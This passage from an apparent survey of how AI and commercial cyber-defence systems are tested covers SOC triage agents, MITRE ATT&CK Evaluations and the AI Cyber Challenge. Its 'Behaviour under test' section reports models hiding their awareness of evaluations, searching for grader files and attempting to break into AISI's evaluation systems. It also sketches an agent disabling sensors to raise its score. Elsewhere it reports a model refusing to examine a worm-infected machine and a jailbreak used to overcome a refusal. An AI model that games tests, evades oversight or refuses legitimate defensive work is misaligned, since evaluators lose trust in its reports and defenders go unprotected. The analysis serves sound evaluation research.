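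Not all of the cases reproduce real incidents. When an original alert had turned out to be harmless, the team created an attack case by staging an attack in the same environment. They also constructed the harmless cases, for example from administrative work that resembles an intrusion or from files that the owner had deliberately made public.

The agent's reported rates are 97.1% for detecting attacks and 73.4% for rejecting false alarms. The detection rate is consistent throughout the paper, but the results for the four categories of alert add up to 219 correct rejections out of 319, or 69%. Begimher and colleagues compare the agent with experienced analysts, who they say reject 70% to 80% of false alarms and detect 85% to 90% of attacks. At 69%, the agent would fall just below the analysts' range for false alarms instead of inside it. The comparison is loose with either figure because the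 analysts' rates come from working security operations centers, not these 794 cases.

The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, escalating more than half of them. Its only evidence was CloudTrail, Amazon's log of actions in a cloud account, which does not record what programs do inside a machine. It still detected 96.3% of the attacks in this category, so it seems to have escalated when it could not see enough to decide. That is sensible when a person receives the alert. The benchmark's summary score gives detection nine times the weight of rejecting false alarms, on the grounds that a false alarm "wastes analyst time but causes no direct security harm". An agent that isolated machines based on the same verdicts would need a different weighting.

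Begimher and colleagues also counted the facts the agent found that were not in the alert, to catch agents that only reword it. The agent found about 42% of the expected new facts in cases of unauthorised access but only 18% in cases involving malicious files. The overall figures for this measure are unreliable, because 68.4% of attack cases are reported as yielding at least five new facts and only 64.6% as yielding at least three, which is impossible.

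In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, the October 2026 study that replayed recorded logs, the agents showed the opposite tendency and closed too many alerts. The study compared five ways of organising one language model, GPT-4.1, as an investigator. The logs came from four days on a test network built by the Austrian Institute of Technology, and 225 of the 1,247 sampled alerts belonged to a staged attack.

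In the simplest approach, the model made up to three searches and then decided. It missed 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), and none of the more elaborate approaches did better. One approach, which took a majority vote across three investigations, missed 54.2%. Another had the model write and answer questions to check its decision before finalizing it. This approach missed 70.2%, mostly because the checking overturned 132 correct decisions and corrected only 25 wrong ones.

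Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing. Agents using ReAct, an approach in which each result guides the next search, wrongly closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of their searches returned a record and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as evidence that there was no attack, but a search can come back empty because it covers the wrong machine or the wrong ten minutes. Harder alerts may also produce more empty searches, so the comparison does not prove that the empty results caused the errors.

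All five approaches missed the same 26 attack alerts, compared with about nine expected if their errors had been independent. Like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the five tended to fail on the same cases, probably in part because they used the same model and searched the same logs. Only two of the 26 alerts were identical to harmless log entries, so most were possible to recognise.

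The sample is less varied than its size suggests. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden folders or for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. Two detection rules, both for web requests that the server rejected, also produced 220 of the attack alerts, and neither produced a harmless alert in the sample. A filter that escalated everything from those two rules and closed the rest would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts without a false alarm, beating every agent in the study. The filter would be useless on a network where ordinary visitors also send faulty requests, but its result shows that a system can score well on this sample, as on the Mirai recording that defeated Kitsune, by using a shortcut that has little to do with investigation.

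The misses are mistakes under the study's labels, though many security operations centres would regard scanning as an attempt rather than an intrusion. Only two of the alerts came from the intruder gaining higher privileges. That is too few to show whether the agents recognise a break-in that is succeeding.

The study also tested its own design, AIDA, in which one agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. Closing an alert requires stronger evidence than escalating it. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and caught 23 of the 26 that the other approaches had missed. On a smaller sample, the first agent working alone did almost as well as all three together, so much of the gain probably comes from that agent's instructions rather than the debate. The researchers had adjusted those instructions on 170 other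 alerts from the same recording, while the five standard approaches had no such advantage. Without further adjustment, AIDA then caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recording with more varied attacks. This is better evidence that the design works, though both recordings came from the same collection.

### Finding the rest of the intrusion

After deciding that an alert is real, a responder still has to find out how the intruder got in, what else they touched and how they might return. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models on SIABench, a collection of 25 such investigations with 229 questions in total. The models had to examine recorded network traffic, copies of computers' memory, malicious files and deceptive emails. The best model answered every question correctly in only 8 of the 25 investigations.

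A model can answer most questions correctly and still make errors in most investigations. With nine questions per investigation, roughly the average here, a model that has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly would finish 39% of investigations without an error. Accuracy was also lower on harder investigations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 87% of the questions correctly in the easy memory investigations and 33% in the hard ones.

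The 25 investigations came from websites where junior analysts train, and people have published solutions to these exercises. To make it harder for a model to recall an answer from its training data, Jajodia and colleagues renamed files, reworded the descriptions and removed company names. They also rewrote leading questions. "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" became a question about whether there was any sign of scanning and, if so, from which address. The new wording contains less of a hint, but the model still learns from it that it should look for scanning, and responders don't get that hint at the start of a real incident.

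SIABench has a separate set of 135 alerts for triage. Jajodia and colleagues produced the alerts by running two public collections of network traffic through standard detection software. They then matched each alert to the collections' labels to decide whether it was genuine.

*SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave its agents less guidance. The researchers, from Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, attacked ten cloud machines over a network and saved a copy of each disk. They chose operating systems and methods of entry that resembled those in 372 real compromises. Each agent received a disk copy and a security product's alerts and scan results, and had to write reports on the intrusion and a plan for repairing the machine. Only 30% to 40% of the attacker's actions were of a kind that set off alerts, and an agent would find traces of the others only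 by looking for them.

Wang and colleagues tested 23 models and scored them on 280 specific points. No model found and fully dealt with everything on any of the ten machines. The models were better at finding malicious programs, files and connections (75.4% on average) than at finding the mechanisms an intruder installs to survive a restart or a clean-up (58.8%). If the owner removes the malicious programs, files and connections but misses these mechanisms, the intruder may be back within a day.

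Every model scored lower on its repair plan than on its findings. GPT-5.5 scored 70.7% for detection and 36.0% for planning. The plans usually began correctly, by stopping a malicious process or deleting a file, but left out steps such as changing stolen passwords or checking that the machine's normal services still worked. The agents did not carry out their plans, so the test could not show whether a command would fail or a repair would break something.

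Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, with 79.0% for detection and 65.7% for planning, but it refused every attempt at one of the ten machines, which was infected with a worm (a self-spreading program). Wang and colleagues averaged its scores over the other nine. Counting the refused machine as zero would drop its combined average from first place to seventh. Jajodia and colleagues had a similar problem with GPT-5 and overcame it with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model ignore its restrictions, but few companies would run their defences that way. For an owner, a responder that refuses to examine a worm has failed, whatever the reason, and leaving refusals out of the average hides that failure.

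The three language models that graded the SecRespond reports were also among the models tested. This could bias the results towards some models, although the two graders from OpenAI and Google did not favour their own companies' models, most of which finished in the lower half.

These scores are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were the newest models from their developers in SecRespond, and both companies have released stronger ones since. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, detection rose from 69.5% to 79.0% and planning from 56.4% to 65.7%, so today's models would probably score higher. But newer models did not always do better. Kimi K2.6 scored lower than K2.5 on planning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the earlier Gemini 3 Flash on both measures, so a company that changes the model behind its agent has to test the agent again.

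### Behaviour under test

When a test is repeated on a newer model, the model may recognise that it is being tested, a difficulty that did not arise with rule-based software. The model's training data includes a great deal about security exercises, and a network with twelve machines and an invented company name may look like one.

During the development of OpenSec, Barnes noticed that models took containment action less often when the emails and logs lacked realistic details about where they came from and how far to trust them. Barnes infers that an unrealistic test may make an agent look more restrained than it would be in use, but gives no figures. The models may have held back because they recognized the scenario as artificial. However, an alert with no stated source is also weaker evidence, so a model that treated the incident as real would have reason to hold back too.

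Most of what researchers know about models' suspicion of being tested comes from evaluations of systems other than defensive agents, chiefly tests of whether a model will misbehave. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank article, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

Testers can't rely on a model's output to reveal that it has recognized a test. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor, so searching its output for remarks about being tested would have missed most of the cases in which it recognized the test. Based on AISI's tests of models before release, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

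*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) summarises a talk by a researcher at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research. It reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers suppressed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they strengthened that awareness. A model that suspects it is being tested may therefore look safer than it is.

A defensive agent that suspects an exercise might isolate machines freely because no one will lose any work, or it might investigate more carefully because someone is grading it. A tester could find out which by staging the same incident twice, once with obvious signs of an exercise and once with as few as possible, and comparing how often the agent acts. If the rates differ, the rate from the more realistic version is the better guide to its behavior in deployment, though it may still be wrong if the agent recognizes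 that version as an exercise too.

Some models try to get a good score without doing the task. Hobbhahn describes models searching during tests for files with names like "grader.py", which might contain the marking program. AISI has used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations, and treats the rates it finds as minimums because the monitor may miss some attempts. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a test of hacking skills so that it was impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

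A defensive agent has more opportunity than most agents to raise its test score without stopping the attack, because its job requires access to logs and control over machines. If a test counts the alerts remaining after an hour, an agent that can change the logging settings could score well by switching off the sensor that produces them while the attack continues. The tester can prevent this by keeping the scoring program and a second copy of the logs on machines the agent cannot reach, as the Crate researchers did with their monitoring servers, and by checking the attacker's own record of which machines it controls.

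## Commercial products against the recorded methods of known attackers

MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, has run the best-known public test of commercial security products, the ATT&CK Evaluations, since 2018. In this test, a form of adversary emulation, MITRE's staff carry out a known attacker group's recorded techniques step by step on a network that a vendor's product is monitoring. Vendors volunteer to take part. MITRE publishes the results without ranking the vendors, who then publicize their own performance.

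### How MITRE stages an attack

Trifiletti describes the preparation in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. A threat-intelligence team chooses a group, studies public reports and samples of its malware, and breaks the group's methods into a sequence of steps called the emulation plan. A second team builds the attack tools and a network to use them on. A third works out what traces each step leaves and what a product should detect. Vendors then install their products before the attack begins.

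Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) recounts one of the 2025 attacks from a participant's point of view. The attack imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group linked to a ransomware attack on a British retailer. An employee of an invented company received an email about a login update and logged in on a fake site, which gave the attacker a working session. The attacker looked around the network, moved into the company's Amazon cloud account, created a new administrator there and copied files to storage outside the company. A legitimate administrator also ran several of the same commands, so seeing one of them was not enough to identify the intruder.

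MITRE divides each step into sub-steps and records the level of detail the product reported about each one. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains the levels.

| Level | What the product reported |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Telemetry | A record that the event happened, without an alert |
| General | An alert that the event looks malicious |
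| Tactic | An alert that also gives the attacker's purpose |
| Technique | An alert that gives both the purpose and the method |

The last three levels count towards "analytic coverage", the figure that vendors tend to treat as their score.

In the 2024 round, each vendor's test took several days, according to Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. In the detection phase, which came first, products were not allowed to block anything, so the attack always ran to the end. Vendors then had a day to change settings or add detection rules before a retest. The protection phase came last and allowed blocking. It used short sequences of techniques instead of one long attack, so an early block could not hide how the product would handle later stages, as one did with Defender in the Horizon3.ai laboratory.

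MITRE also added harmless background activity in 2024 and began counting alerts, because some products had issued thousands in a single scenario. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) reports 20 harmless activities in the detection round and 30 in the protection round.

### From poor scores to perfect ones

In 2024, MITRE tested products from nineteen vendors by imitating two ransomware gangs, LockBit and Cl0p, and North Korean attacks on Mac computers. About two-thirds of the products detected less than half of what they faced, according to Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE’s stresstest?* (2025). William Booth, who ran the programme, told CyberScoop that some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates.

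Under the formula Axelsson used, an alert is evidence of an attack only if the product responds to attacks more often than to harmless activity. If a product detects 50% of attack steps and raises alerts on 60% of harmless activities, an attack is slightly less likely after an alert than before it. However, the detection round included only 20 harmless activities, so a single false alarm changed the false alarm rate by five percentage points.

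The average detection rate was much higher in 2025, close to 100% according to Techzine, and CrowdStrike and Sophos both announced perfect detection. The change in participants explains some of the increase. Of the 19 vendors from 2024, 11 did not return, and three others joined, for a total of 11. MITRE had also changed the attackers, added cloud systems and reconnaissance, and put more emphasis on a few informative alerts. The higher average therefore doesn't show that products improved. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, warned against comparing results across years in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), because each year's test differs greatly from the last.

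Perfect detection can also mean a lot of work for a security operations center (SOC). Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* found that Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds of alerts, while CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET combined related events into a handful for each scenario. Sophos's customers might not see all of those alerts, since many were low or medium priority.

### Several percentages from one record

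After the 2020 round, CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps of the attack. Shen and colleagues checked the claim against MITRE's data. The 20 steps contained 174 sub-steps, and CrowdStrike's product recorded nothing for 22 of them. It recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of those. The same performance can therefore be described as 100% of steps detected, 87% of sub-steps recorded or 37% of sub-steps raising an alarm.

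Qualys (2024) similarly announced that it had detected every major step of the two ransomware attacks. Further down, the announcement reports that Qualys detected 36 of 40 sub-steps for LockBit and 18 of 19 for Cl0p. These are good results, but a buyer who read only the headline would not know that Qualys had missed any sub-steps.

It isn't clear that a product should detect every technique. One technique in the catalogue, T1059.004, is opening a Unix command window, which programmers and administrators do all day. Forrester notes that the 2024 test included another everyday technique, running an AppleScript, in its harmless background activity. A product that raised an alert every time either of these happened would get credit for detection, but its frequent false alarms would be a nuisance in most offices.

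Some of the 2024 scores also depended on success at an earlier stage, so one missed alert could count as two failures. This makes the gap between two products' scores look larger than the difference in what they missed.

### When to block

Only the protection round tests a product as an autonomous defensive system, because the product does not act in the other parts. Shen and colleagues analysed nine protection tests from 2022, involving 22 vendors. In two of the tests, 21 of the 22 products blocked the attack. They did so at different stages, but the success rate counts early and late blocks equally. One attack began with a malicious Word document, and 19 products had stopped it by the time the document downloaded and ran further malware. In the other, the intruder logged in with a stolen password and ran a malicious program. Only about half of the products reacted at that point, and most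 of the rest reacted once the program was gathering information about the system.

The lowest success rate on Windows was 12 out of 22, in a test whose only two actions were copying the contents of a disk and copying the Windows registry, which stores the system's settings. Shen and colleagues accept that these actions alone are usually not suspicious enough to trigger an alarm. Forrester makes a similar objection to the short sequences in the 2024 test, one of which packed files into an archive and sent them elsewhere. Employees also do this for legitimate reasons, so a product that allowed it may have responded correctly. The 2022 results don't count false positives, so a product that blocked everything would have looked perfect.

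In 2025, MITRE devoted one of its seven protection tests entirely to harmless activity. Forrester reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos each blocked some of that activity. Cybereason had announced zero false positives in the 2024 round, which included 50 harmless activities. Even if those 50 had been a random sample of office work, a clean record would have been consistent with an error rate of up to 5.8%.

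MITRE dropped another of the seven tests, in which the attacker tampered with the system that handles logins, because malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from legitimate administration. That is a sensible reason to drop a test, but defenders still have to make the distinction. The British Library's staff faced much the same problem when they had to decide whether an administrator's login was genuine.

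Only five tests with attacks remained. By the earlier calculation for clean runs, a product that passed all five could still fail on up to 45% of attacks, even if MITRE had chosen the five at random. Like recorded traffic, the tests leave out much of what follows a block, including the attacker's search for another way in and the disruption to real users.

### Preparing for a known attacker

Techzine calls the Evaluations "a kind of open-book test". MITRE (2024) announced in January that it would imitate ransomware gangs and North Korean attacks on Macs, and the results came out in December. The vendors' engineers had months to read the same public reports as MITRE's engineers.

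Those reports can reveal much of what a test contains. The second attacker in MITRE's 2025 test was Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group. Sophos found that much of one scenario appeared to come directly from a Trend Micro report on the TONESHELL malware. MITRE's version hid its code inside other programs using the same chain of Windows commands, and one command differed from the original only in a long number. Trend Micro was one of the 11 participants, so it had apparently written the source for part of its own test.

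Sophos considered the imitation mostly accurate but noted some unusual features. The attacker moved from the first computer straight to the server that controls the network's accounts, without first stealing a more powerful account. In the Scattered Spider scenario, the supposed office computers ran in the same Amazon organisation as the cloud servers.

Vendors can also tune their products to the test. According to Techzine, some responded to the new background activity in 2024 by raising alerts on all kinds of noise, which would have overwhelmed a real SOC. MITRE marks detections that appeared only after a change of settings, but Prinos and Brush note that the published results don't disclose what the vendor changed. A customer therefore can't copy the settings or judge whether they would be tolerable in daily use.

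Clancy considers preparation part of the test's purpose because it gives vendors a reason to improve their products beforehand. Customers benefit if those improvements reach them. But the score then shows what a product can do after months of preparation for a named attacker, with the vendor's engineers choosing the settings. Prinos and Brush cite a separate test by Karantzas and Patsakis, who ran four attack scenarios against 11 commercial EDR products. Most products neither blocked nor logged the majority of the attacks. The attacks and settings were different, so the contrast doesn't measure the effect of preparation, but it is a reason not to expect near-perfect detection from a product out of the box.

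### Departures and a rival test

The number of participating vendors rose from 12 in 2018 to 30 in 2022, then fell to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne followed in September. All three said they wanted to focus on developing their products.

Clancy agreed that the test takes a lot of vendors' time. He also acknowledged that his team at MITRE, which tries to make the test harder every year, may have gone too far, and that an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the tests "vendor theater" that brought publicity rather than better security.

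Palo Alto Networks (2025) claimed 100% detection at the most detailed level in the previous two rounds, and Microsoft was still advertising its results in December 2024, so fear of a poor result doesn't obviously explain the departures. But a company that has already announced a perfect score can gain little from another test.

MITRE promised to revive the forum for the 2026 round, and in February 2026 it set up an advisory council for the whole ATT&CK programme. In May, Field Effect (2026), which monitors customers' networks, announced it would take part in that year's Evaluations. It did not say which of MITRE's tests it meant, and it was not among the 19 vendors in the 2024 enterprise round. As of early December, no results from a 2026 enterprise round appear to be public, but MITRE released the previous two sets around the second week of December.

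The British testing company SE Labs has launched a competing programme called PIVOT. *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026) lists Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos among the participants. Palo Alto Networks joined a year after leaving MITRE's test to save engineering time, so it was probably not objecting to independent testing in general.

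SE Labs began its attacks in July 2026 and expects to publish results in January 2027. It plans to report whether a product merely noticed an attack, stopped it before serious harm was possible, or detected it but let the attacker continue. That would avoid counting early and late blocks alike. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will examine the evidence before publication. But PIVOT also imitates known groups, so it has the same difficulty with unfamiliar attacks.

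### What it means to cover a technique

Vendors also advertise the share of ATT&CK techniques that their products cover, and some buyers treat it as a measure of safety. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules of the commercial products Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. The rules covered between 48% and 55% of the catalogue's 191 techniques. For Splunk and Elastic, the share fell to about 25% when the researchers counted only rules that the vendors rated as high-risk, which analysts are likely to look at first.

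A product "covers" a technique if at least one of its rules carries that technique's label. One Carbon Black rule, for example, checks for the use of the Windows program wevtutil to clear logs, and is labeled T1070, Indicator Removal. An intruder who destroyed the logs with a different program would be using the same technique without triggering the rule. About one technique in ten had only one rule in each product.

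In MITRE's tests, detection of a technique could depend heavily on how the attackers carried it out. In the 2020 round, every product recorded the technique Archive Collected Data, in which an intruder packs up files before stealing them. In 2022, when the attackers did it differently, only one of 30 products recorded it, and none raised an alarm. Shen and colleagues concluded that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring detection.

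The labels are also inconsistent across products. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular pieces of malware, for which at least two of the products had dedicated rules. For 19 of them, no two products shared a technique label. Elastic and Splunk have almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labels this as an attacker communicating with a captured machine, and Splunk labels it as data theft. Both labels are reasonable, but the products get credit for covering different techniques.

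Full coverage would not be a sensible goal either. None of the three products had a rule for 53 of the techniques. The researchers judged the available detection methods ineffective for 21 of these, often because they would raise too many false alarms. Others happen outside what the products monitor, such as an attacker reading about a company on social media.

MITRE advises against treating the catalogue as a checklist. Its staff told Virkud and colleagues that the catalogue may not include new behaviour, because they add only what people have repeatedly verified. Even so, staff at a company that assesses cyber risk said that some of their customers take 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

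### Companies that test themselves

MITRE's emulation procedures are public, so a company can replay an attack on its own product without entering the Evaluations. *MITRE Cybersecurity Evaluation Reveals Industry-Wide Protection Gaps, VectorCertain Claims 100% Block Rate* (March 2026), a press-release article, reported that nine participants in MITRE's 2025 round blocked at most 31% of attacks and showed no protection against identity-based threats. It also reported a 100% block rate in VectorCertain's internal testing.

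Neither side of this comparison is reliable. MITRE had dropped the test of tampering with the login system, so a blank result there doesn't mean a vendor failed. The 31% depends on what VectorCertain counted, because a product that stops a ten-step attack at the second step has blocked the attack but only one of its ten steps.

VectorCertain's own figure is weaker evidence than a vendor's result in the Evaluations. Participants know which group MITRE will imitate, but a company replaying a published plan can know every command beforehand. It can also adjust the product and repeat the attack until everything passes, then report only the last run. An outside tester could prevent this by fixing the settings in advance and varying the commands. The tester would also need to include harmless activity, as MITRE now does.

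## Automatic repair tested on planted software flaws

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that DARPA ran with the US health research agency ARPA-H, required entrants to build software that finds and repairs security flaws in well-known open-source programs. Entrants did not know what the flaws would be, whereas vendors in MITRE's Evaluations learn months ahead which attackers to prepare for.

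In these tests, the threat scenario is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, not an attack in progress, and the defensive action is a change to the program's code. A tester can easily check a claimed flaw by running the program on an input supplied by the security system and seeing whether it crashes. Checking a repair is much harder because the repair must remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

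### Flaws planted in real programs

Forty-two teams entered the competition and seven reached the 2025 final, which Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyse in *SoK*. The seven systems worked on 53 challenges for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The systems had 12 hours to search a whole program in some challenges, and six hours to examine a recent change to a program in others. All seven combined language models with fuzzers, which are programs that generate huge numbers of inputs.

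The organisers planted the flaws in copies of real programs, so no working software was at risk. Accounts differ on how new the flaws were. In DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025), a podcast, the programme's manager calls them novel and says no person or language model had ever seen them. Trail of Bits, one of the finalists, says in *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC's scored round is underway* (2025) that they were often historic flaws the organisers had put back. If a flaw is old, a model may have memorised its published fix. Zhang and colleagues, who had the organisers' data, say that most were handmade and modelled on past flaws to avoid this problem. A model could not simply recall the fix for a handmade flaw, but a variation on a known flaw may still be easier than a flaw of an unfamiliar kind.

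Planting the flaws also left clues. A few of the flaws were backdoors with a "flag" label, as in hacking competitions, and a system could repair them by deleting the labelled code. In the challenges based on a recent change, every change with a planted flaw had between 163 and 1,407 altered lines, and every change without one had more than 3,000, so a system could have told the two apart by counting lines. There is no sign that any finalist did so, but the same sort of shortcut made the Mirai recording too easy.

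### Points for speed and patches

A patch earned up to 6 points, an input that proved a flaw existed earned up to 2, and a correct verdict on a warning from another tool earned up to 1. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline. A system could earn up to 7 more points by correctly linking the proof, patch and warning for one flaw, but a wrong link turned the bonus into a penalty. The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor, where r is the share of submissions that were correct:

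accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

A system that submits a proof immediately and a patch halfway through the time allowed would earn 2 points for the proof, 4.5 for the patch and 3.25 for linking them, or 9.75 in all. If half its submissions on that challenge were wrong, a factor of 0.9375 would reduce its total to 9.1 points.

The organisers made the rule lenient so that teams would experiment. A system with 2 points for a proof gains up to 6 more if its first patch is right and loses 0.125 if it is wrong. Ignoring the linking bonus and the time decay, the system should submit any patch with more than about a 2% chance of being right, though the penalty grows with repeated failures. A maintainer (someone who looks after an open-source program) would be unlikely to welcome patches with such a low chance of being right.

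A patch that stopped the crash but broke the program, failing the project's own tests, earned no points but did not reduce the accuracy factor. The organisers reasoned that maintainers' automatic tests would catch such patches. This is fair when a person decides whether to install the patch, but scoring for a system that installed its own patches would need to penalise lost availability.

### Fifty-four flaws out of how many?

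Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Patches took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152.

Sources disagree about the number of planted flaws. *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, a slide deck by the programme manager, Carney, gives 70, of which 77% were found and 61% patched. DARPA has since corrected the total to 63 after a review by the contest's administrator, and Zhang and colleagues also count 63. The correction raises the shares to 86% found and 68% patched. DARPA's podcast and many news reports use the old total.

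DARPA does not explain what happened to the other seven flaws. They may have been in five challenges that the organisers left unscored because the challenges had no harness, the small program that feeds inputs to the code under test. The systems patched 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of those they found, but DARPA's corrected page wrongly gives 68% as the share of "vulnerabilities identified" that were patched.

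In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA (2024) also credited them with finding one real flaw, in the database program SQLite3. The rise in the share of planted flaws found, from 37% to 86%, is too large to dismiss, but the rules also changed. In the semifinal, systems ran in a tightly restricted environment and could submit a patch only after proving that the flaw existed.

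The totals also combine the results of seven systems, but an owner would probably install only one. Team Atlanta's winning system received credit for 43 proofs and 31 patches, including any for real flaws rather than planted ones.

### What the scoreboard hid

Zhang and colleagues found that the ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Their group has a stake in the results, since it includes members of the winner, Team Atlanta, and of Kudu Dynamics, which helped to organise the contest. However, this finding does not make the winner's techniques look better.

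| Team | Final score | Patches counted | Accurate under contest rules | Problem during the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 37 | 83.8% | Unavailable for every challenge on one Java library |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 24 | 79.2% | No activity after the third of seven phases |
| Theori | 210.7 | 63 | 31.7% | No activity after the fourth phase |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 60 | 23.3% | Bursts of invalid patches |
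| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 | 100% | Configuration fault |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 4 | 75.0% | Fault in submitting patches |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 3 | 33.3% | Crashed after producing over 1,200 proofs of one flaw |

Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early on, and Team Atlanta built most of its lead after their systems had stopped. The team 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-highest score for proofs, but its submission fault left it with 14 points for patches, compared with Team Atlanta's 171. Theori would have finished second without its accuracy penalty of 16.3 points. The ranking would mislead a buyer who read it as a measure of skill at finding and repairing flaws, although buyers also need a system that doesn't stop halfway through the week.

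To find out how hard the flaws were, Zhang and colleagues tried standard techniques on them. Many copies of an ordinary fuzzer, run in parallel, found 34 of the 63 flaws, 30 of the 40 in C programs and only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. For repairs, they used two agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly repaired 33 flaws, and MultiRetrieval, a simple agent specialised in patching, repaired 31.

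These techniques had an easier task than the contest systems. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, counted the best of three runs, and gave the repair agents an input that triggered the crash. Even so, they estimate that a system that reliably applied such techniques and did nothing else would have finished in the top three.

Mundane problems caused the finalists to miss many of the easier flaws. Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, needs 47 harnesses of about 455 MB each, and building them exhausted some systems' disks or memory. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked each proof once discarded valid proofs. Another program contained five flaws so alike that several systems treated them as duplicates. Some systems recognised the pattern and repaired all five together, so the 63 flaws provide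 less evidence than 63 independent trials would.

The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzer had missed, often because a language model could work out the required file format or encoding from the code. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges based on a recent change, which indicated roughly where to look.

### Patches that pass every test and are wrong

The contest judged patches by running tests. A patch had to stop every crash-triggering input that any team or the organisers had for the flaw, and the patched program had to pass its existing tests. Some of the 43 flaws counted as patched may therefore not have been properly repaired.

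Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches from their two baseline agents to measure how much automatic checks can miss. Two people independently examined each patch that had compiled, stopped the crash and passed the project's tests. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 patches (37.7%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (45.6%). These rates describe two simple agents using one older model, not the finalists, although Georgia Tech (2026) presents them as rates for AI-generated patches in general.

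One rejected patch was for Commons Compress, a library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, which redirect the computer to another file or folder. If the library doesn't check them, an attacker can use a link to reach files outside the folder where the user is unpacking the archive. The correct repair checks where each link leads and leaves legitimate links as they are. The agent's patch instead replaced relative links with absolute ones.

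Suppose an archive contains a link called "current" that points to a neighbouring folder, "version2", and Ana unpacks it in /home/ana/app. With the agent's patch, the link points to the full path, /home/ana/app/version2. The link works, the attack fails and the tests pass. But if Ana copies the folder to another computer, the link still points to that path, which doesn't exist there, and any program that relies on the link stops working. None of the project's tests covered this case.

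When developers fix a real flaw, they usually write a new test that specifies the correct behaviour. In *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected such tests for 209 past flaws in 20 projects and ran three repair systems on those flaws. Over 40% of the patches that passed the usual checks failed the developers' new tests.

In one case, PHP's range() function, which lists the values between two endpoints, crashed when its endpoints were the number 9.9 and the text "0". The developers' repair treats the text as a number and returns ten values, from 9.9 down to 0.9. The automatic patch prevents the crash by rejecting the input with an error message. Both passed the old tests, but only the developers' repair returned the list that the new test required. The new tests also miss some defects. When Yu and colleagues compared the patches that passed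 them with the developers' own, just over 70% were equivalent, while others were needlessly complex or had other defects.

When the organisers plant a flaw in an existing feature, the tester could also run the original code and the patched version on thousands of harmless inputs and investigate any difference in the results. This would have exposed the altered links in Commons Compress if the inputs had included an archive with a relative link. The method doesn't work for a feature written specially for the contest, because no original version exists.

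Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the repair test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of agent and model from February 2026. The best combination correctly repaired about 45, up from 33 for Claude Code a year earlier. But reviewers still rejected about 20% of the best combination's passing patches and about 40% of the worst's. Each combination ran only once, so small differences between them mean little.

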